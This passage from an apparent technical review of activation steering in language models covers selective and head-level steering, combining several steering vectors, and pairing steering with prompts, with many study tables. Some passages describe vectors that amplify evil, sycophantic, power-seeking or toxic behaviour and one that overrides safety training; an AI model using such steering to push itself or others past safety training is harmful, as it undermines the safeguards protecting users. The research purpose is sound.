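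They also tried steering only when Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, flagged a prompt as unsafe. It flagged none of the MT-Bench questions, so steering couldn't lower the score on them. With this classifier, the original model did about as well overall as the trained model did without it. Much of the later research has likewise left the model's weights unchanged and changed where or when steering applies.

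### What else the vector contains

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, and none was clearly best. But the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, probably because each had also picked up features of the prompts used to build it.

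In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) argue that the residual stream makes this problem worse. Because the stream also carries facts, places and times, a vector taken from it may include much that is unrelated to the trait. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a chronically helpless character. A model judge scored trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100.

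Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. Extra content in the vector doesn't readily explain this, because adding the vector and subtracting it shift that content by the same amount. They attribute the difference to amplification pushing the model toward text it would rarely produce, while suppression brings it back toward its usual manner. This fits the idea that unfamiliar activations cause damage.

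Some of the asymmetry could instead be trait loss. The coherence score penalised hallucinations, so a model steered to hallucinate would lose points even if steering did no other damage to the text. But the same pattern appeared for all six personas, including the humorous and passionate ones, which don't require false statements.

### Finding the heads that control style

Izawa and colleagues looked for the components that produce the persona so that they could intervene more cleanly. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs together.

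The researchers calculated a difference-of-means vector before and after each part and compared the vectors across layers. In the residual stream, the persona's direction changed sharply after one attention part, at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then stayed nearly constant. When they steered the output of each part in turn, only these attention parts strongly increased the trait, except for the hallucinating persona in Qwen, which responded at layer 19.

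They then scored each head in the chosen layer by how much it contributed to the layer's persona vector:

**score of head i = ⟨vᵢ, v₁ + v₂ + … + v_H⟩**

Here vᵢ is head i's part of the difference of means, and H is the number of heads. Suppose three heads contribute (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (3, 1). Their scores are 9, 4 and −3. The head that contributes (3, 0) therefore matters most, and the one that contributes (−1, 0) works against the persona. In each real model, the same three heads ranked highest for all six personas.

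As a check, Izawa and colleagues prompted Qwen to adopt the personas and set the output of high-scoring heads to zero. The persona scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed stable. Zeroing random heads did not cause a similar drop in persona scores.

They next compared steering at these heads with steering elsewhere. For every coherence level from 80 up to a common maximum, they took the highest trait score each method could reach, then averaged those scores. This compares the methods at equal coherence, so a method can't do well just by steering less. The table shows three of the tests in which they amplified a persona.

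| Where the vector acts | Qwen, humorous | Llama, "loser" | Llama, hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |

Steering the attention heads produced more than three times as much humour on Qwen as steering at the usual position after the MLP. Across tests of both amplification and suppression, steering the heads did best in 11 of 12 on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

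These results support the view that ordinary vectors carry harmful extra content, but they don't show that the residual stream is always a bad place to steer. On Llama, steering the stream just after attention beat steering the heads by 18 points for the hallucinating persona, and it also worked best for amplifying evil and sycophancy. Some of the benefit therefore comes from choosing a better point in the same stream. Steering the heads toward harmful personas also sometimes reduced MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did.

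The approach may also be harder to use on larger models. Heads of this kind appeared in several layers of both Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

### Leaving out some of the tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested whether steering has to affect every token. They built vectors from sparse-autoencoder features and applied them to a random share of tokens at a fixed strength. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. When the target was fear or sadness, steering 70% of tokens kept over 75% of the effect.

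On Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition increased with the share of tokens steered, so steering fewer tokens made the text more fluent. But steering half the tokens at the same strength also halves the total push. If steering every token was already on the flat part of the S-shaped curve, steering them all more weakly might have worked just as well. The best strength also rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so sparse steering partly replaces frequent small pushes with occasional larger ones. Showing that skipping tokens is better in itself would require a comparison with weaker steering of every token at the same trait level.

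### How selective steering chooses its tokens

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues deliberately choose which tokens to steer in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. Their methods, StTP and StMP, use a direction for the trait and a boundary between activations that show the trait and those that don't. The researchers found both by training a simple classifier on the average activations of contrasting answers, such as honest and dishonest ones.

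At each token, the methods measure the component ρ of the activation along the trait direction. If ρ is at or above the boundary m, they leave the token alone. If it is below, they correct it:

**StTP: ρ′ = s**

**StMP: ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)**

StTP moves every token below the boundary to the same target value s, which lies α standard deviations beyond the average for answers with the trait. StMP scales the correction to the token's distance from the boundary, and at α = 1 it moves the token to its mirror image on the other side.

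Suppose m = 4, s = 7, α = 1 for StMP, and uniform steering adds 3.

| Original ρ | Uniform | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Neither selective method moves the token at 6. They differ most on the token at 3.5, just below the boundary. StTP moves it by 3.5, and StMP by only 1. This is why StTP lost so much MMLU accuracy when steering Llama toward honesty, where neutral tokens lay around or below the boundary.

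Selective steering can still shift the activations of the tokens it steers by a large amount. In the main honesty test, for example, Herbster and colleagues set α to 36 for StTP and to 4 for StMP.

### Selective and uniform steering compared

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that told it to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive toward distressed users, then tried to steer it back to honesty or compassion. A model judge scored the answers. The table also shows how much steering changed accuracy on MMLU's ordinary exam questions, which was 82.2% without steering.

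| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | −13 | 78 | 87 | −7 |
| StTP | 77 | 87 | −16 | 75 | 91 | −4 |
| StMP | 62 | 89 | −3 | 71 | 95 | 0 |
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |

Uniform steering and StTP reached nearly the same level of honesty, but StTP lost slightly more coherence and accuracy, so being selective brought no benefit for this trait. StMP preserved far more accuracy, but its answers scored 13 points lower on honesty, so it may have done less damage partly because it steered less.

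The results for compassion are more favourable. StTP came within 3 points of uniform steering on the trait, lost 3 fewer points on MMLU and scored 4 points higher for coherence, though the coherence difference is within sampling error. StMP lost almost no accuracy, but its compassion score was 7 points lower.

The coherence scores are close partly because Herbster and colleagues chose each setting to maximise the trait while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its level under the good prompt. Within that limit, uniform steering on Llama produced about as much of both traits as the better selective method.

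The results on Qwen3.6-27B are better evidence that selectivity helps. Compassion scores were 77 with StTP and 78 with StMP, against 71 with uniform steering, all with a coherence of 95. The selective methods stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered MMLU score, while uniform steering lowered it. The selective methods produced more of the trait with less loss of accuracy, so they weren't simply steering less.

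The widest gap was in a toxicity test, in which the researchers used the system prompt to instruct Llama to insult people. Uniform steering raised the non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0, StTP to 83.1 and StMP to 79.0. They also used AlpacaEval, in which a model judge compares steered and unsteered answers to ordinary instructions, and a 50% win rate for the steered answers means no loss of quality. Uniform steering won only 6% of comparisons at the strength they used, but the selective methods stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength tested.

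StTP and uniform steering score nearly the same on non-toxicity, but those scores come from layer 26, while the AlpacaEval results come from layer 29. Uniform steering might have done less harm at layer 26. Still, some of the AlpacaEval gap probably reflects a real advantage, because the selective methods lost so little at any strength.

Uniform steering also made replies more repetitive as conversations went on. Over ten turns with a distressed user, all three methods restored compassion on Llama, but repetition within each uniformly steered reply rose from about 4% to 18%. It rose less with StTP and stayed stable with StMP. In single replies, raising uniform steering above the chosen strength increased the average length from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens.

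Most of the measured advantage of selective steering comes from ordinary prompts, where the model already behaves well and usually needs no steering. This makes it useful for a safety measure that runs all the time. Selective steering would help less with a new trait such as curtness, because most tokens in an ordinary answer might fall below the boundary and be steered anyway.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that might prevent StTP's failure on neutral text. The method weakens steering when an activation already shows the desired behaviour, and weakens or stops it when the prompt is unlike the examples used to build the intervention. Other researchers have designed token-level methods for steering several traits at once.

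### How much of the loss is avoidable

The worst damage seems to come mainly from applying steering crudely. Past a certain strength, more steering adds little of the trait while the text keeps getting worse, so a lower setting avoids much of the harm and keeps almost all of the trait. Choosing a better position more than tripled how much humour Qwen could express while staying highly coherent. In the toxicity test, selective steering avoided nearly all the loss on ordinary instructions, though the mismatch in layers makes that result less certain.

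Some loss remained after these improvements. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama toward honesty, coherence fell from 94 to between 87 and 89 with all three methods. The model scored 95 when a prompt asked it to be honest, so honesty itself doesn't explain the drop. The steered model, however, was still instructed to deceive, and the conflict between that instruction and the vector may have made its answers less coherent. On the compassion test, StMP lost no coherence.

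No fixed share of the quality loss is therefore inherent to steering. The loss can be close to zero when the strength is moderate, the position is well chosen and the trait is easy to separate from ordinary text. It is likely to be larger when the trait makes the model write very differently from usual, and gentler methods have so far reduced that loss more often than they have eliminated it.

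## Several steering vectors at once

A company might want its assistant to be concise, formal and warm at the same time. The simplest way to do this with steering is to build a vector for each trait and add them all. If each vector does some harm alone, we would expect answers to get worse with every extra one. The claim that vectors do more harm together than the sum of their separate losses is stronger and needs different evidence.

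If the losses in answer quality from individual steering vectors add up, an evaluator can test each vector alone and predict the result of any combination. Otherwise, every combination needs its own test, and ten vectors already make 45 pairs.

### The interaction between two vectors

Let Q(0) be the quality of unsteered answers, Q(A) and Q(B) the quality with each vector alone, and Q(AB) the quality with both. The interaction is the difference between the observed score for the pair and the score we would predict by adding the separate losses:

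**interaction = Q(AB) − Q(A) − Q(B) + Q(0)**

Suppose unsteered answers score 90 out of 100, and steering with each of two vectors alone gives 80 and 78. The separate losses are 10 and 12, so if the losses add, the pair should score 68. If the pair scores 55, the interaction is −13, meaning that 13 points of the loss appear only in combination. If it scores 68, the interaction is zero, but the answers are still 22 points worse than unsteered ones.

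We could also reasonably predict the combined score by multiplying the fractions of quality that remain under each vector. These are 80/90 for the first and 78/90 for the second, which gives 90 × 80/90 × 78/90 = 69.3. Adding the losses gives a similar prediction, 68, because the losses are small. If each vector alone halved the score to 45, the additive prediction would be 0 and the multiplicative one 22.5. An observed score of 15 would then be better than the additive prediction but worse than the multiplicative one, so an evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results.

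The limits of a scale can also hide an interaction. In Sprejer and colleagues' test, Auto Steer lowered the 8B model's MMLU accuracy from 64.1% to 32.2% for humorous answers and 33.3% for emotional ones. Adding those losses predicts an accuracy of 1.4% for answers that are both. A model reduced to guessing would still get about 25%, so the formula would give an interaction of +23.6, as if the vectors had protected each other, when in fact accuracy could hardly fall any further. A ceiling has the opposite effect. If a judge gives full marks to text with slight flaws, two vectors can look harmless alone and harmful together even when the underlying damage is additive.

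An interaction can also appear just because the total steering is stronger. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, applying the same weak vector twice does four times the harm of applying it once. For two different vectors with strengths α and β, their formula implies an extra loss, beyond the two separate ones, of about:

**αβ · Cov(M_A, M_B)**

M_A is higher for words more typical of trait A, and the covariance is positive when the same words are typical of both traits. We should therefore expect vectors for joy and affection to cause a larger loss together than the sum of their separate losses, and the losses from vectors for unrelated traits to be roughly additive. This result applies only to weak steering in a model with no later layers, but it shows that vectors can interact without any special conflict between their traits.

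### Summed and averaged vectors

How far several steering vectors move an activation depends on how researchers combine them. Suppose n vectors are orthogonal (at right angles to each other) and each alone would shift the activation by a distance α. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding them all shifts it by α√n. Some researchers instead scale each vector to length 1, take the mean and multiply it by α. The mean has length 1/√n, so the activation moves α/√n in total and only α/n along each trait's direction.

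The table works this out for α = 1. These figures are arithmetic, not measurements from a model.

| Vectors | Length of sum | Push per trait | Length of mean | Push per trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Averaging four vectors gives a shift a quarter as long as summing them does. If averaging produces more coherent text, the reason may be weaker steering rather than a better combination of the vectors.

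### Thirty-six writing styles, up to four at a time

Subbiah and colleagues tested combinations of up to four vectors on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their 36 styles come from PLUME, a benchmark in which each imaginary user wants summaries or emails written in a particular set of styles. Some styles were hard to steer even alone. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal tone worked well on simple everyday questions, while rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet worked badly. Many vectors also had less effect when the model wrote a summary or an email.

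The researchers had already tuned a strength and a layer, either 16 or 20, for each vector alone. They then compared four ways of applying two vectors.

| Method | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | α₁v₁ + α₂v₂′, where v₂′ is v₂ without its component along v₁ |
| Separate layers | α₁v₁ at one layer and α₂v₂ at another |
| Tuned mean | (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂) / 2 |
| Mean of unit vectors | The mean of v₁ and v₂ after shrinking both to length 1, times a single α |

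The methods overlap because, when two vectors have different tuned layers, the orthogonalised method and the tuned mean both apply them at separate layers. When the tuned layers are the same, the separate-layers method moves the second vector by just one layer.

A model judge scored the results from 0 to 100. The table shows the average expression of the two traits, how far it fell below the single-vector scores, and coherence.

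| Model | Method | Expression | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Orthogonalised | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen | Separate layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen | Tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen | Unit mean, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen | Unit mean, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama | Orthogonalised | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama | Separate layers | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
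| Llama | Tuned mean | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama | Unit mean, layer 16 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama | Unit mean, layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Averaging unit vectors at layer 16 kept Qwen's text almost perfectly coherent but reduced trait expression the most. The method used an α of 30, about twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer. Averaging two vectors halves the push for each trait to about one average vector length. This is equivalent to a strength of 1, the lowest in the researchers' initial search for single-vector strengths, which ran from 1 to 5. The orthogonalised and separate-layers methods used the tuned strengths, so they probably steered more strongly in most cases.

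Weaker steering explains the Llama results fairly well, since averaging the vectors reduced trait expression somewhat and made the text much more coherent. On Qwen, however, averaging at layer 20 produced at least as much trait expression as the three methods with tuned strengths, and much more coherent text. Those three methods had probably steered past the point where more strength helps. The averaged result on Qwen was still uneven, with one trait scoring 63.0 and the other only 49.7.

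### More than two styles

Subbiah and colleagues tested larger combinations on PLUME's summaries and emails, with a judge scoring each style from −2 to 2. The styles became weaker with every method as they added vectors. With four vectors, most methods had an average score of zero or below, so the requested styles were mostly missing. The three methods that use tuned strengths also produced incoherent text.

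When Subbiah and colleagues averaged unit vectors instead, coherence rose with the number of traits. This is expected from the geometry because they kept α fixed. Going from two orthogonal vectors to four halves the push toward each trait and shortens the total shift by about 30%. They recognise that α probably needs to increase with the number of traits. Until someone tests a larger α, we can't tell whether averaging can produce all four styles and keep the output coherent.

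### Whether these losses exceed the sum

The paper reports coherence scores for pairs of vectors but no matching scores for single vectors or the unsteered model, so the interaction can't be calculated for coherence.

Subbiah and colleagues' tuning rule allows a rough check of whether coherence losses add up. The rule let average coherence fall as low as 75, and many vectors may therefore have ended up close to that limit. If the unsteered model scored 100 and each vector alone scored 75, a pair would score 50 if the losses were additive. The three methods with tuned strengths scored between 37 and 48 on Qwen and between 48 and 65 on Llama, so additive losses could explain most of the drop.

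On these assumptions, the lowest score, 36.8 for orthogonalised vectors on Qwen, would mean an interaction of about −13. But the average score for single vectors is unreported and may be lower than assumed, because the researchers tuned each setting on only five questions and some vectors made the text incoherent even alone, especially on Qwen. If that average were 68, seven points below the assumed value, the prediction would be 36 and the interaction would disappear.

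### One vector for language and another for length

Earlier research also had trouble combining vectors. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) found that steering general coding ability with a single vector was about as effective as steering the narrower skill of writing Python. Merging several behaviours into one vector was much less successful. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that the behaviours interfered with one another when van der Weij and colleagues summed the vectors and added the result at one place.

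Kang and colleagues suspected that unsuitable layers and strengths caused such failures. One of their combinations made a model answer English questions briefly and in another language. They built difference-of-means vectors from sentences in English and the target language, and from prompts with and without an added request such as "Be concise". They scaled every vector to length 1 and tested each one alone at four layers and five strengths on two Llama and two Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

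The vectors worked best at different depths. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers put the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14. Language steering failed almost completely at every strength on the latest layer they tried. Subbiah and colleagues' search covered only layers 16 and 20, so it would have missed a style that was easier to steer at an earlier layer.

Kang and colleagues scored the pair by the harmonic mean of three measures: how often the answer was in the target language, how much shorter it was than the unsteered answer, and whether it was relevant and coherent. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so a combination that produces short but incoherent answers scores poorly.

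Steering often produced both traits together, and most languages scored well on Qwen2.5-14B. But results varied widely between languages, and steering generally did worse on average than a prompt asking for both traits. Llama 3.1 8B, which both groups used, did worst. The paper's more favourable conclusion, that vectors combine reliably at the right layers, depends largely on its other combinations, which did better than prompts on average.

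Even an answer that the paper lists as a success has problems. Asked in English how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is, Llama 8B gave a German answer that translates as "Vaccines protect against infections: – No infection: No illness, no pain." The answer is brief and in the right language, but it never explains herd immunity, and the German uses the wrong form of "no" twice. The missing explanation may be trait loss, because the model was steered to be brief, but brevity is less likely to explain the grammatical errors.

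### Why the two studies differ

Applying the vectors at separate layers can't fully explain Kang and colleagues' better results, because Subbiah and colleagues did the same and got coherence scores below 50. The shifts also still combine, because the residual stream carries the shift made at layer 6 to later layers, where it adds to the one made at layer 14.

The choice of strength probably matters more. Subbiah and colleagues maximized each trait within the coherence limit, which left little room for a second vector. Kang and colleagues chose the strength that best balanced the trait with relevance. A vector at that strength may do less harm alone, so adding another is less likely to ruin the text.

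Traits also differ in how easily they combine. An answer can be short and still be fully in German, whereas each sentence of a summary written as a rhyming screenplay has to fit both the screenplay format and the rhyme.

A loss of quality is also harder to see in Kang and colleagues' results, because their main comparison is with prompts, not unsteered answers. An interaction can't be calculated cleanly from these results either, because the models could write up to 512 tokens when steered toward conciseness but only 64 when steered toward a language alone. A difference in relevance between the two conditions could come from cutting off the language-only answers.

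### Warmth without sycophancy

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 7B warmer and less sycophantic. They had in mind a therapy assistant that comforts people without agreeing with everything they say. This is difficult because the vectors for warmth and sycophancy point in similar directions.

They report results for the traits, but not for answer quality, under all four conditions needed to calculate an interaction. The model chose between two answers to each question, and the table shows how often it chose the sycophantic or the warm one.

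| Condition | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Steered away from sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Steered toward warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, by ordinary addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |

For warmth, the interaction is 30.0 − 26.5 − 66.0 + 61.5 = −1.0. For sycophancy, it is +6.0, so the combination reduced sycophancy slightly less than predicted. The percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 questions per trait. With a sample of that size, both interactions could easily be due to chance.

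When the sycophancy and warmth vectors are combined, their effects on warmth add almost exactly, although Ogasawara and colleagues describe the two traits as interfering with each other. Steering away from sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points by itself, and the warmth vector alone raised it by only 4.5. The pair performed badly because the sycophancy vector already had a large side effect on warmth. An evaluator who had measured that side effect could have predicted the result without testing the combination.

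### Separating traits that overlap

Overlap between vectors makes it hard to control how strongly a combination steers toward each trait. Ogasawara and colleagues' vectors also include one for seeking power and one for coordinating with other AI systems, which have a cosine similarity of 0.87. If both have length 1, adding them moves the activation by 1.87 along each direction, almost twice as far as intended. Adding one and subtracting the other moves it by only 0.13 in each intended direction.

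One solution is to set each trait's component to a chosen target instead of adding a fixed amount, as StTP does for tokens below its boundary. But when the vectors overlap, setting one component can undo another. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and we want components of 1 and 0 along them. Starting from an activation of (0, 0), setting the first component gives (1, 0). Setting the second to 0 then moves the activation to (0.64, −0.48), which lowers the first component from 1 to 0.64.

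Ogasawara and colleagues describe each activation as a weighted sum of the trait vectors plus a remainder. They set all the weights at once and leave the remainder unchanged, so the result no longer depends on the order of the vectors.

The new method gave better control than ordinary addition on Llama 2. For pairs of traits with strongly overlapping vectors, changing the strength of one vector made the other trait's score vary by an average of 1.51 with ordinary addition and 0.83 with the new method. Results on Qwen3 8B were mixed. The new method gave a wider range of control than ordinary addition when the other trait was steered down (0.69 against 0.54), but a narrower range when it was steered up (0.38 against 0.62).

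In the test of warmth and sycophancy, the method raised the share of warm answers from 30% to 43% without changing the share of sycophantic ones. A second version, which adds to the amounts instead of setting them, reached 42%. This second result is puzzling because, by the paper's formulas, increasing the amount of one vector is the same as adding that vector in the usual way. The gain must come from some other difference, perhaps in the steering strength. Both results are well below the unsteered model's 61.5%.

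None of these results measures answer quality. When a model judge scored open-ended answers, it was instructed to look only for the target behaviour and ignore factual errors.

### Three vectors for more trustworthy answers

Ogasawara and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B to be more truthful, less toxic and less biased. They tested it on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Toxigen (toxic statements) and BBQ (social stereotypes). Each question had two options, so guessing would score about 50%.

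| Condition | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 63.0 | 89.0 | 59.5 |
| Added, original strength | 43.5 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Added, limited strength | 54.0 | 81.0 | 59.0 |
| Set to a target | 84.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Set after separating the traits | 78.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |

At their original strengths, the added vectors made the model worse at all three things they were supposed to improve. When each vector was limited to the range where more steering had reliably increased its trait, the model recovered most of the loss on two of the benchmarks. Separating the overlapping traits did not help further, since the model scored slightly higher on every benchmark when the targets were set without that step. The strength of the vectors and how they were applied therefore mattered more here than overlap. The paper doesn't give matching scores for each vector alone, so we can't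 tell how much of the initial loss came from combining them.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, had earlier used the same three benchmarks. Their method, MAT-Steer, learns the vectors through training, along with a gate for each trait:

**h′ = h + G₁(h)v₁ + G₂(h)v₂ + … + Gₙ(h)vₙ**

Each gate G is a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the token's activation. Training pushes the gates toward zero for activations that already show the desired behaviour, and favours applying few vectors to each token. It also penalises vectors that point in similar directions. The method rescales the edited activation to its original length.

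Combining steering vectors can improve several aspects of an answer at once. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, from 48.1% to 57.6% on Toxigen and from 51.8% to 60.3% on BBQ. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, because Ogasawara and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier paper's data split and their unsteered model scored far higher on Toxigen than the earlier paper's did.

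Nguyen and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time and measured the effect on TruthfulQA.

| Version of MAT-Steer | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61.9% | – |
| Without the penalty for similar directions | 59.7% | −2.3 |
| Without rescaling | 59.9% | −2.1 |
| Without encouraging few vectors per token | 58.1% | −3.9 |
| Without protecting good activations | 57.4% | −4.6 |

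Keeping the vectors apart helped, but skipping tokens that didn't need steering helped more. This agrees with the results for selective steering with single vectors, where most of the benefit came from not changing text that was already fine.

### Adding more targets to MAT-Steer

Nguyen and colleagues also steered toward up to five qualities at once: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4o scored the answers on each quality, and the answer with the higher average score won. When steering toward all five, MAT-Steer won 71.6% of comparisons with ITI, a simpler steering method, and 55.8% of comparisons with LITO, its closest competitor.

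MAT-Steer's lead over several other methods grew with the number of targets. Going from one target to four increased its advantage over ITI by about nine points. This could happen if MAT-Steer's answers stayed equally good or if they got worse more slowly than ITI's. A higher win rate against another method is consistent with either, and the paper doesn't report win rates against the unsteered model for this test.

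A different experiment gives better evidence of how an extra target affects accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues added a set of science questions to the original three tasks, average accuracy on those three fell by only 0.3 points with MAT-Steer and by 1.1 points with LITO. This suggests that when vectors are selective and trained, adding a target can reduce accuracy very little, at least on multiple-choice questions.

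### Why removing overlap doesn't prevent loss

Making two steering vectors orthogonal removes any component of one along the other, but the total shift can still be large. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) add up to (1.6, 0.8), which has length 1.79. Removing the overlap changes the second vector to (0, 0.8) and shortens the total to 1.28. That is longer than either original vector, so it may still take the activation outside the range that later layers can handle. When the vectors point in partly opposite directions, removing the overlap makes the total longer. For example, the sum of (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) has length 0.89, which increases to 1.28 after orthogonalisation.

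Removing the overlap can also weaken the intended trait. In the first example, the second vector's push along its original direction falls from 1 to 0.64. If the overlap included something both traits depend on, such as the emotional language shared by warmth and enthusiasm, the second trait may become less clear. Someone may then increase the second vector's strength to compensate and bring back the damage.

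Orthogonal steering vectors can still favour the same words, because later layers don't necessarily respond to the directions that researchers use for steering. Suppose the model scores the word "lovely" by adding an activation's two coordinates. The orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then each raise the score by 1, and together they raise it by 2. The simplified theory predicts an excess loss when vectors favour the same words. Ong and colleagues also found that cosine similarity is a weak predictor of side effects, which is another reason not to assume that orthogonal vectors combine without excess loss.

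Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be orthogonal to combine well. They found that the vectors for language and conciseness were nearly orthogonal at most depths but overlapped slightly in later layers, more so for languages that need more tokens. They propose that this overlap made the pair less reliable. They call the evidence preliminary, and the effect of overlap is hard to separate from the fact that some languages are harder to steer or shorten. At most, the evidence suggests that overlap is a warning sign, without showing that orthogonal vectors are safe to combine.

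Some traits also conflict however their vectors are arranged. An answer can't explain every step and be one sentence long. Ogasawara and colleagues point to a connection between sycophancy and warmth that their linear method couldn't remove, but their specific explanation is unconvincing. They found that activations for highly sycophantic answers stayed close to those for cold answers. If that similarity mattered, steering away from sycophancy should have made the model warmer, not colder.

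### Growing losses and excess losses

The evidence indicates that quality tends to fall as people add more vectors at the strengths they would use alone. Subbiah and colleagues' tests on two models show this most clearly, and the collapse with three vectors at their original strengths fits the same pattern. But the decline isn't inevitable, since MAT-Steer added a target with almost no loss of quality, and Adarsh and colleagues' corrective second vectors often undid a side effect of the first. When averaging the vectors keeps the text coherent, it may also make the requested traits too weak to notice.

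These studies don't establish that two vectors together reduce quality by more than the sum of their separate losses. None of them gives quality scores for the unsteered model, each vector alone and the pair in the same setup. The warmth and sycophancy results cover all four cases, but they measure traits, not answer quality, and they are close to additive. A loss larger than the sum is plausible when steering is strong or the traits favour the same words. For now, a poor result from two vectors is better explained by their individual side effects and total strength, unless measurements show that these don't fully account for it.

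## Steering combined with prompts or fine-tuning

A deployed steering vector will usually run alongside a system prompt, and often on a fine-tuned model. These combinations differ from a pair of vectors because only the steering vector edits the activations during generation. A prompt can produce some of the trait by itself, so a weaker vector may be enough. Developers can also apply the vector during fine-tuning and remove it before deployment.

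### Summaries under a steering vector

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) compared steering vectors, prompts and the two combined on summaries of messenger chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered four traits: focus on a given topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. They used difference-of-means vectors on thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, at strengths from −5 to 5.

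They measured quality mostly with automatic scores for repetition, perplexity and similarity to reference summaries. To check these scores, they used a model to rate a sample of summaries from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the results. The simplicity scores suggest that these summaries came from steering with the readability vector, and that positive strengths made the text simpler.

| Strength | Faithful to source | Fluent | Simple |
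|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The summaries were simplest at a steering strength of 0.5, with almost no loss of quality. Stronger steering made them less fluent and less faithful without making them simpler. Braun and colleagues say the substantial losses occur above a strength of 2, but the judge's fluency score had already dropped by nearly a third at 1.5.

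As steering strength increased, the summaries first included invented facts that suited the trait, then repeated words associated with it. Invention was more common with sentiment than with readability, probably because a cheerful summary of bad news needs cheerful events. One article covered the airline Finnair after the loss of flight MH17 over Ukraine. The unsteered summary from Llama 1B reported that people on social media had criticised Finnair's handling of the tragedy, and that the airline had then backtracked on its claim that it didn't fly over Ukraine. With positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the summary said that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". It also said that Finnair sent its sympathy to Singapore Airlines, although the lost aircraft belonged to Malaysia Airlines.

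Toxicity was the hardest trait to produce. On Llama 8B it appeared only at strengths of 2 and above, but quality had already fallen substantially above 1. Braun and colleagues attribute the difficulty to safety training, which the vector could override only by pushing the activations far outside their usual range. Larger models generally tolerated strong steering better than small ones.

### Whether a prompt allows a weaker vector

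Each prompt asked for a summary and added a short request, such as using simple language or emphasising positive outcomes. The table compares prompts and vectors on news articles with Llama 1B. Topic focus runs from 0 to 1 and sentiment from −1 to 1. Reading level is a US school grade, so a lower number means simpler text.

| Condition | Topic focus | Sentiment | Reading level |
|---|---|---|---|
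| Steered at −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 | 14.3 |
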